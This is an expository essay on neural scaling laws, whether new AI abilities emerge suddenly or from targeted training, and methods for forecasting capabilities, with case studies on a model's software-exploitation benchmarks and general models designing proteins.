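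In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that even if models learn in jumps, their average loss falls smoothly with size because the curve is the sum of many jumps. They suppose that prediction depends on separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. In their account, some quanta are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first.

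Number the skills from the most to the least common, and let the chance that a piece of text needs skill k be proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is now a positive constant. A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly wherever it needs a rarer one. Adding up those cases gives

loss ≈ a + b × n^−α

where a is the loss that would remain after learning every skill and b is a constant. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large can hold ten times as many, and its loss follows a smooth power law in its size. A curve of this kind is known as a scaling law.

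The researchers built a task with 500 separate puzzles where these assumptions held. They set α = 0.4, so the most common puzzle came up about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that language models follow it.

Evidence from real text is mixed. Across six Pythia models, the loss fell by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the curve. Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual pieces of text. For a few, it dropped sharply at one model size, as it would if predicting them depended on a single skill. For most, it fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on many skills. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove,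 since many small jumps can look like gradual improvement.

Later researchers have kept the general idea but disagreed about its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time, and proposes a "domino" version that seems to match published results better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses quanta to explain why a larger model helps less when there is little new text to train on. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and others split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

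Schaeffer and colleagues call the quanta hypothesis very interesting, and accept that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to because of how they are scored. Both explanations can apply to a complicated ability. Planning a research project, for example, presumably requires many skills. If each new skill improves the plan a little, planning will improve gradually even though the model learns each skill suddenly. But if the project fails whenever one skill is missing, the success rate will rise steeply, as in the ten-step calculation. Experiments on repeating a string, adding numbers and counting 1s can't show which case is closer to the truth, because those tasks are far simpler than planning research. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested were also small, with fewer than a billion parameters each.

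### Size, training time and release date

Graphs of these abilities use different horizontal axes, and writers often move from one to another without noticing.

| Horizontal axis | What changes from point to point | A jump along it |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The number of parameters, in separately trained models | The usual result in the addition task goes from failure to success |
| Training time | How far one model has got in its training | Induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion pieces of text |
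| Release date | Anything that developers have changed since the last model | PaLM succeeds on tasks that older, larger models fail |

The ability to do the repetition task appears suddenly during a single model's training, but increases more gradually with model size. During training, the probability of the correct answer jumps from one saved copy of the model to the next. As size increases, a growing share of models learn the task, and they take less training on average to learn it.

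Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training computation, which depends on both a model's size and the amount of training. Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but took about as much computation to train, because it trained on more text. Both did well on MMLU, so the threshold looks similar for the two families when measured in computation, but four times higher for Gopher when measured in parameters.

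Release date is the least informative of the three because many things change between releases. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did about as well as guessing. The later PaLM did better than chance with only 62 billion parameters and less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A graph by date would show a jump on these tasks, and a reader might wrongly credit it to size. The rise in record scores on Humanity's Last Exam is hard to interpret for the same reason, because the scores come from different companies' systems with different tools.

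DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often during training, and the agents in ForageWorld suddenly began to travel much further during theirs. There is less evidence of sudden changes in search agents. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong compared their model's research habits before and after training, which can show whether a habit became more or less common but not how suddenly it changed.

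## Abilities that developers say they did not train for

Outsiders rarely know why a new model can do something the previous one couldn't, because developers often change the model's size, data and post-training together. The developers know what they changed, and some have announced abilities that they say they did not train for. A prominent case from 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill in computer security. It is a general-purpose language model, not a system trained only to gather information, but it raises the same question as the plans in DeepResearcher's runs about how directly training rewarded the ability.

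### What such a claim needs

To show that an ability was unrewarded, a developer has to disclose what the model trained on and what earned reward. Zheng and colleagues disclosed both for DeepResearcher. A general assurance that the ability was not trained for is much weaker evidence, because a model can acquire an ability from pretraining text that describes it, from examples it imitates, or from a task that rewards something very close to it.

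Supporting the claim also requires a comparison with an earlier model that lacked the ability, preferably one trained on the same tasks. If the later model was trained on different tasks, those tasks may explain the difference.

The test must also differ from the training in kind, which takes more than new questions. A student who has worked through twenty years of past papers hasn't seen this year's exam, but nobody would credit general education for the student's skill at exams.

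### How large the step was

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model can find unknown flaws in software and turn flaws into working attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" it to do these things. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

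The researchers compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, but in several hundred attempts it turned them into working attacks only twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Two academic benchmarks published soon afterwards also showed a large gap. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, which gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in one browser component, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the same harness.

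The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

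The average number of steps completed rose less, from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview. As in the ten-step calculation, a moderate improvement on individual steps can take a model from never finishing to sometimes finishing. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

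*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks to estimate the size of the advance as a single number. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains some of the disagreement about how much Anthropic had achieved.

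The evidence of a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, confirmed one minor flaw from Mythos Preview's findings and rejected four others as false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. The ability to exploit flaws is therefore the main one that needs explaining.

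### Direct training as an explanation

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks. This is an outsider's inference, but a reasonable one. Security suits reinforcement learning well, because checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic had also been testing its models' security skills for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training tasks with little extra work.

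Opus 4.6's record suggests that such training could have worked. If "several hundred" attempts means 400, two successes give a rate of 0.5%. A group of 16 attempts would then have about an 8% chance of containing a success, enough for GRPO to learn something from. Reinforcement learning could have started from an ability that the earlier model already had but rarely showed.

Supporters of this explanation also point out that the gains were largest in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas. More pretraining usually brings moderate gains across many areas, while a much larger gain in one area usually comes from training aimed at it. However, a general improvement could also produce a much larger gain on tests that count only complete attacks, which weakens this argument.

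Mythos Preview's general ability had also jumped. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses an index that combines many kinds of benchmark to argue that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. That would put the model at least four months ahead of the usual pace in general ability, compared with about seven months in security. The security figure is so uncertain that the two leads could easily be the same. They are also based on different benchmarks and trends, and the security trend may partly reflect direct training.

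Anthropic's own explanation also has a problem. The company says the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them, but a month earlier it had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The two skills can therefore improve at different rates. Exploitation may lag behind repair and then catch up quickly because it takes more steps, but training aimed at exploitation would produce the same sequence.

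Testing a model on previously unknown flaws rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar flaws in training. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Cheng and colleagues made a similar check with 12 programs that handle money on blockchains. Reports of attacks on these programs first appeared after every tested model's training data ended, and Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12.

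### What Anthropic would have to disclose

A developer can truthfully say it did not "explicitly" train a model to attack software even if the model practised repairing security flaws or solved programming tasks that happened to involve them. Some retellings omit this word. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a much stronger claim.

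Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then gave the model "substantial post-training" meant to make it an assistant with the values the company wants. This description does not list the training tasks, but the model very likely saw some material on security, since the public internet contains many reports of flaws and discussions of how to fix them.

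The most useful disclosure would be a list of the post-training tasks for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, showing how many rewarded finding or exploiting flaws.

| Tasks that rewarded exploiting flaws | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| None for either model | Anthropic's explanation is right, and the ability was not directly rewarded |
| Few for Opus 4.6, many for Mythos Preview | Direct training probably caused much of the step |
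| About the same for both models | Training rewarded the ability, but general gains probably caused the step |

In the last case, each side would be partly right. The list should also cover examples the model imitated, since a collection of successful attacks could teach the skill without any reward. Even a full list would leave some doubt about the middle case, because many other things changed between the two models. Anthropic could reduce that doubt by training a copy without the security tasks and comparing it with the original, though this would be expensive for a model of this size. If Anthropic worried that publishing the list would help others build the same ability, it could show the list to an outside auditor instead.

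Without that information, outsiders can't confirm either explanation, and results from later models don't help much. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other developers can clearly reach this level, but Astra is also a stronger model in general, so its score fits both explanations.

### Proteins designed by a general model

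OpenAI's November report, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, describes general-purpose models, again not trained only to gather information, that design proteins using reasoning and code, without calling specialised biology models to generate the designs. This is a different kind of claim because it concerns the tools the models used while working, and it does not establish what they had practised in training.

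A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Designing one that attaches to a chosen target requires a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes in the first laboratory experiment, making small proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets.

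Every target had at least one success, but the successes were unevenly spread. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of the results, lists 18 for one target and only one for another. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes, reported a success rate of 19%. That rate comes from a separate experiment, so it can only be roughly compared with these results.

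The helpers may have contributed a great deal to the 10.9%. As an invented example, suppose one raw design in a hundred would attach to its target. If a screening model discarded nine designs in ten without losing any good ones, the success rate among the rest would be 10%. The sequences also matter, because a good shape is useless if the chain doesn't fold into it. Researchers could run shapes from a simpler program through the same helpers and compare the success rates to measure GPT-6.2's contribution.

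In a second round, the researchers tested sequence writing. They started from six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and redesigned the three loops that attach to the target. Of 182 new versions, 128 (70%) attached. In a similar test on pieces of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still attached. These rates are much higher than in the first round, but the task was easier in one respect because the starting proteins already attached to their targets.

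The general models compared best with specialised ones in tests run on computers. In one benchmark, models design a protein around a fixed piece of structure. An internal OpenAI research model succeeded on 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit against proteins, compared with 50% for a specialised program. It scored 0.57 at ranking how mutations affect a protein's stability, up from 0.41 for GPT-5.6.

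Drawing on OpenAI's report, oaoage notes that some of these benchmark scores may reflect memorised answers. The models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be stable, safe and effective. Still, the results show that a general model can do useful design work in a field where researchers had relied on specialised models. In one case, the model proposed how two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction.

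It is harder to say whether OpenAI trained for this, though it had the means to. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, that it trained on protein data. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* presents a model built for the life sciences, including protein engineering. Some of the same data or tasks could have gone into GPT-6.

An outside test provides some evidence against one such claim. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. He then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. A model should do much better on the real proteins if it has learned from large numbers of sequences, but not if it has only read about famous proteins.

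| Model | Advantage on real proteins over shuffled ones |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9 points |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.4 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 points |

The two latest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if they had learned from sequences. The training data is a better explanation than emergence for the rise from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2, though the rise alone could look like an emergent ability.

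GPT-6.2 shows no sign of the same training, which makes it more likely that its designs come from general knowledge of chemistry, geometry and programming. But the test would probably not detect reinforcement learning on a modest number of design tasks, and it did not include the internal model that produced OpenAI's best results. A similar test would be hard to build for Mythos Preview. Few people write about obscure proteins, so skill at predicting them suggests training on a particular kind of data, but a model could learn much of what it needs to exploit software from ordinary code.

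## How well new abilities can be predicted

Developers commit most of the computing power for a large model before they know what it will be able to do. A reliable forecast of an ability like Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software would give them time to prepare safeguards. To make one, they have to predict the model's prediction error from its computing power, its test score from that error, and its usefulness in practice from that score. The first step is fairly easy, and most of the uncertainty comes from the other two.

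### From computing power to prediction error

The most widely used scaling law takes account of the amount of training text as well as the model's size. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give its formula, which Hoffmann and others proposed in 2022:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. The constant e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Researchers find e, a, b, α and β by training small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

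Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model has to train on less text. If the developer splits the budget optimally between model size and text, the part of the loss above e falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). When α and β are both 0.3, for example, a hundredfold increase in computing power halves that part.

The constants hold only for one model design and one collection of training text. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better than C4-trained models with the same loss on C4 text, but worse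 than those with the same loss on computer code.

### From prediction error to a score

A small error in the forecast loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose an answer is 50 pieces long and the forecast loss is 0.05 per piece. By the formula behind the ten-step calculation, the chance of a correct answer is exp(−50 × 0.05), or about 8%. The chance is about 14% if the true loss is 0.04, and about 5% if it is 0.06.

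Many researchers skip the reasoning about steps and fit a simple curve directly:

score = a × exp(c × x) + b

where x measures prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are new constants. Lourie and colleagues checked how often such a curve fits, using existing results on 46 tasks. It fitted closely on 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores got worse as the models improved at prediction, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve or showed no trend.

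The 39% figure is for one kind of curve, and a different method might forecast some of the other tasks. The figure also depends on how researchers run the tests. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, gave an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another that offered more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second study, but only because the models' losses were too close together to show one. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check for a predictable trend on each task, in their own set-up, before relying on it.

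Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model's score depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Take a question with two options:

| | Probability of right answer | Probability of wrong answer | Share for right answer | Result |
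|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67% | Correct |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.05 | 44% | Wrong |

The probabilities are small because the model could write many other things. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability that the smaller model does, but it also gives a plausible wrong answer more probability. Forecasting its score would require forecasting both probabilities.

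The researchers measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between computing power and the probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers counted only the probability the model divided among the available options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which had made some apparent jumps disappear in Schaeffer's earlier work, did not restore the correlation, so a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

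When a model has to write its own answer, there are no listed options to compete, but weak models may almost never succeed. One remedy is to allow more attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + B/C^α

to the Pythia models' results on grade-school mathematics problems, with separate constants for each number of attempts k. The constant E, which limits how far more computing power can help, fell to almost zero by about 100 attempts. Forecasts for the most expensive model were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its computing power. With 10,000 attempts, they needed at least about a thirtieth, so more attempts did not extend the range of the forecast.

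### Forecasting from many models

One way to deal with the differences between models is to study thousands of them at once. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models. For each level of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below. This "capability boundary" shows roughly what a developer can achieve with good post-training. It follows an S-shaped curve:

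boundary = y₀ + R × σ(a + b log C)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, y₀ is the lowest score and R is the range above it. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A boundary set far too high would also pass this test, because having 100% of models below it is only two points off. The researchers therefore also used a measure that penalises boundaries for being too high, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks.

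The boundary kept rising on mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that it rose from 3% at the start of the study period to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Model size was the same, so the difference must come from how developers trained the models or from other changes over time. A forecast based on size alone would have missed nearly all of the gain in mathematics.

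The main tests also stayed within the range of computing power covered by the earlier models, so they don't show whether the method can forecast an ability that none of those models had. If a new way of training raises the boundary, the method can show this only after someone has built and tested models trained that way.

### Forecasting from part of a training run

Once training has started, a developer can use the early part of the run to forecast the rest. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to do this, using data from 144 language model training runs, each scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu bases its forecast on the language model's scores over the first 20% of the run and the probabilities that model gives to the words in a long sample of text.

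NeuNeu's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The curves did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave them the language model's true future loss. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks left out of its own training and on model families it had not seen. But it still received the language model's early scores on each task, and it achieved about 90% of its improvement over the fitted curves without using the word probabilities. It would have much less information for predicting an ability whose score stays flat for the first fifth of training. Hu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks.

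A model that can't solve a problem may still predict parts of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this by measuring how well a model predicts each word of an expert's solution. They record ten quantities, such as whether the expert's word is among the model's five most likely words, and average each in eight ways, for instance with more weight on rare words. This gives 80 "proxy metrics", and they select the one that best forecasts the later part of their existing data.

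The researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and forecast its scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points for forecasts based on the proxy metrics, 5.5 for those based on computing power and 5.9 for those based on loss. The proxies were more accurate than both alternatives on only five of the ten benchmarks, so much of their advantage comes from avoiding very large errors.

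On harder mathematics and science problems, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxy metrics but have not yet tested whether the method predicts a model's future accuracy. However, a combination of proxies ranked 18 finished models on hard benchmarks much better than loss did, which suggests the method could detect progress before a model starts getting answers right. The researchers have not yet tested the method on agents.

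### Giving small models a hint

The most direct attempt to forecast a nearly absent ability comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a problem easier by showing the model part of a correct solution, with the final answer removed. In one version the model sees the beginning of the solution, and in another it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has read the solution influences each word the tested model writes. Accuracy then depends on both computing power and the size of the hint:

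accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))

H is the hint level, with 0 meaning no hint. A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve, F is a minimum score, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are fitted constants.

To see why this helps, suppose A is 1, B and F are 0, and the three constants are 2, 6 and −46.

| Operations in training | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
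|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 5% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |

Without hints, both small models would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems, and many different curves would fit those scores. When shown the whole solution, they score 12% and 50%, which shows how much a tenfold increase in computing power helps. The fitted formula then predicts that the large model would score 50% without a hint.

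The researchers tried this on Delphi, a family of open models trained with different amounts of computation. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations solved 0.5% to 2% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K without help. The hinted law, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ to within three percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. In another family, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest models forecast a score of almost 100% on a mathematics competition where the largest model scored 12%. The hinted law's forecast was off by three points.

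In the main Delphi experiment, which averaged several training runs with different random starts at most sizes, the forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average. When the researchers used only the original run at each size, the average error was 10.2 points.

The main comparison leaves out model families in which every model scored zero, because the researchers consider that case trivial to predict. But the case is important for early warning, because a method raises a false alarm if it forecasts an ability that never appears. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem, and such solutions may not exist for the abilities people most want to forecast.

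| Method | What it uses | What it forecast | Error | Tested on absent abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability boundaries (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) | Scores and computing power of thousands of models | Scores of later models with similar computing power | Within 2 points of intended coverage on four of six benchmarks | No |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | Scores and word probabilities from a run's first 20% | The rest of the run | 2.0 points on average | Not separately |
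| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Probabilities along expert solutions | The same model about 18 times further on | 2.4 points on average | Not for future accuracy |
| Hinted scaling laws (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Scores with part of a solution shown | Larger models in the same family | Median of 4.3 points | Yes, on models scoring near zero |

The errors in the table come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The hinted laws have the largest error in points, but they were also used for the hardest forecasts, on which ordinary curves had a median error of 21 points. All four tests were retrospective. The larger or later models already existed, and the researchers could compare several methods against known results. Each method also requires someone to choose the task in advance, so none could have predicted an ability that nobody had thought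 to test.

### Averages and single abilities

Broad averages are easier to follow. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found a rate of 6 points a year for other models.

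In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index. A line rising 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead of that trend. The size of this lead is uncertain because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which can move earlier scores by a few points. GPT-6 Astra's score, for example, was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter.

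Trends in an average can also break. A forecast that added 6 points a year to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 would have given about 144 for November 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. Those three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because they can check answers automatically. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

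Even a perfect forecast of the index would not show which skill comes next. An average of ten test scores rises by five points whether every score rises by five or one score rises from 0 to 50 and the rest stay the same. When Lee compared the leading models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI and a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

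Zhang, Jin and colleagues similarly found that three underlying factors explained about 95% of the differences in models' scores across their six benchmarks, but that only one of these factors rose clearly with pretraining computation. The amount of computation therefore seems to predict a model's general level of ability much better than its particular strengths.

### From scores to useful work

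In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks and the standard both came from one organisation, but the result shows that a record benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

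How useful a score is depends partly on how easily someone can check the result. A programmer looking for a working attack may be satisfied with one success in a hundred attempts, but a company that wants a market report can't choose the best of a hundred drafts without reading them. The same improvement in a model could therefore make it useful to the programmer years before the company can rely on it.

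### What a failed test can show

Success under fair conditions is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a model can have the ability and still fail, because the result also depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts it is given. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for instance, scored zero on mathematics with DeepSeek's instructions, though it could solve many of the same problems without them.

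A lack of tools can have the same effect. Epoch AI found acceleration on every measure except WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused on training models for these conditions, which may explain the result. But Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real acceleration.

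Long tests are expensive, so evaluators often run them only a few times. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the British AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. The evaluator would then report a score of zero, even though an attacker who could pay for more attempts could succeed.

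Evaluators can make a negative result more convincing by trying several sets of instructions, adding suitable tools, allowing more attempts and fine-tuning the model on a few examples of the task. In 2024, Snell and others used fine-tuning for forecasting by training models on different amounts of task data and fitting a curve to the results. If a model still fails after evaluators have tried all these methods, it probably lacks the ability, though a better method might reveal it.

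Scores can also be too high, if test questions have leaked into the training data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for signs of this in 90 models' scores on the 2025 AIME. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected from their results on another mathematics test, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Early warning for search agents

No one has yet published a test of any of the four methods for predicting whether a search agent will start to plan better. The archive problem shows what such a test would need to measure. Suppose an untrained agent reads the index first in 2% of its runs and opens two archives at random in the rest. After reading the index, it opens the listed archive 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

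Its average accuracy is

0.98 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.925 = 0.7535

compared with 0.75 for an agent that never reads the index. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about two percentage points, so nobody would notice the difference. Yet the agent already has most of what it needs. It follows the index far more often than the one time in three at which reading it starts to pay, so reinforcement learning would tend to make the habit more common. If that share rose to 60%, accuracy would reach about 86%.

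A developer could find this out before training by starting the agent from a point where it has already read the index and counting how often it opens the right archive. A few dozen runs would be enough. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose a similar method for agents, in which part of a successful run is replayed as a hint and the model finishes the task. They also mention Yu and others (2026), who gave the beginning of a successful agent's run to base models that almost always failed, so that they could rank the models.

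The hint has to stop before the step being tested. If it includes reading the index, it tests whether the agent can use an index, but not whether the agent would think to look for one. The developer also needs full runs without hints to count how often the agent looks for the index on its own.

Proxy metrics could add a signal that takes less compute to obtain. The developer would give the model a record of an expert's research and measure how much probability it assigns to each of the expert's next queries, without scoring the text of the retrieved pages. A low probability would be hard to interpret, though, because the model might favor an equally good query with different wording.

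The developer could repeat these measurements during training, using saved copies of the agent. The table compares them with the figures developers report more often.

| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | Broad improvement in prediction | A change in the few words that decide the next look-up |
| Accuracy of final answers | Planning that is common enough to raise the score | Planning that is still rare |
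| Number of look-ups | More effort | A better plan with the same number of look-ups, as in the archive problem |
| Success in at least one of many attempts | Rare successes | Whether they came from research, memory or luck |
| Finishing a partly completed run | Skill at the later steps | Whether the agent would take the earlier steps |
| Next action after a change in the budget or the latest result | Choices that respond to what lies ahead | Plans the agent could make with better instructions or tools |

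The last row is the best test of planning because it can distinguish planning from a fixed rule, such as always reading the index first.

All these measurements depend on the harness. An agent can't use an index that its tools can't open, and one limited to two look-ups can't show a plan that needs five. The developer should therefore also test copies of the agent with more look-ups and better tools, especially if the finished product will have them. To test whether the warning signs work, the developer would have to record a forecast before training starts, such as "the agent will read the index first in at least half its runs by step 200", and then publish the result even if the forecast is wrong.
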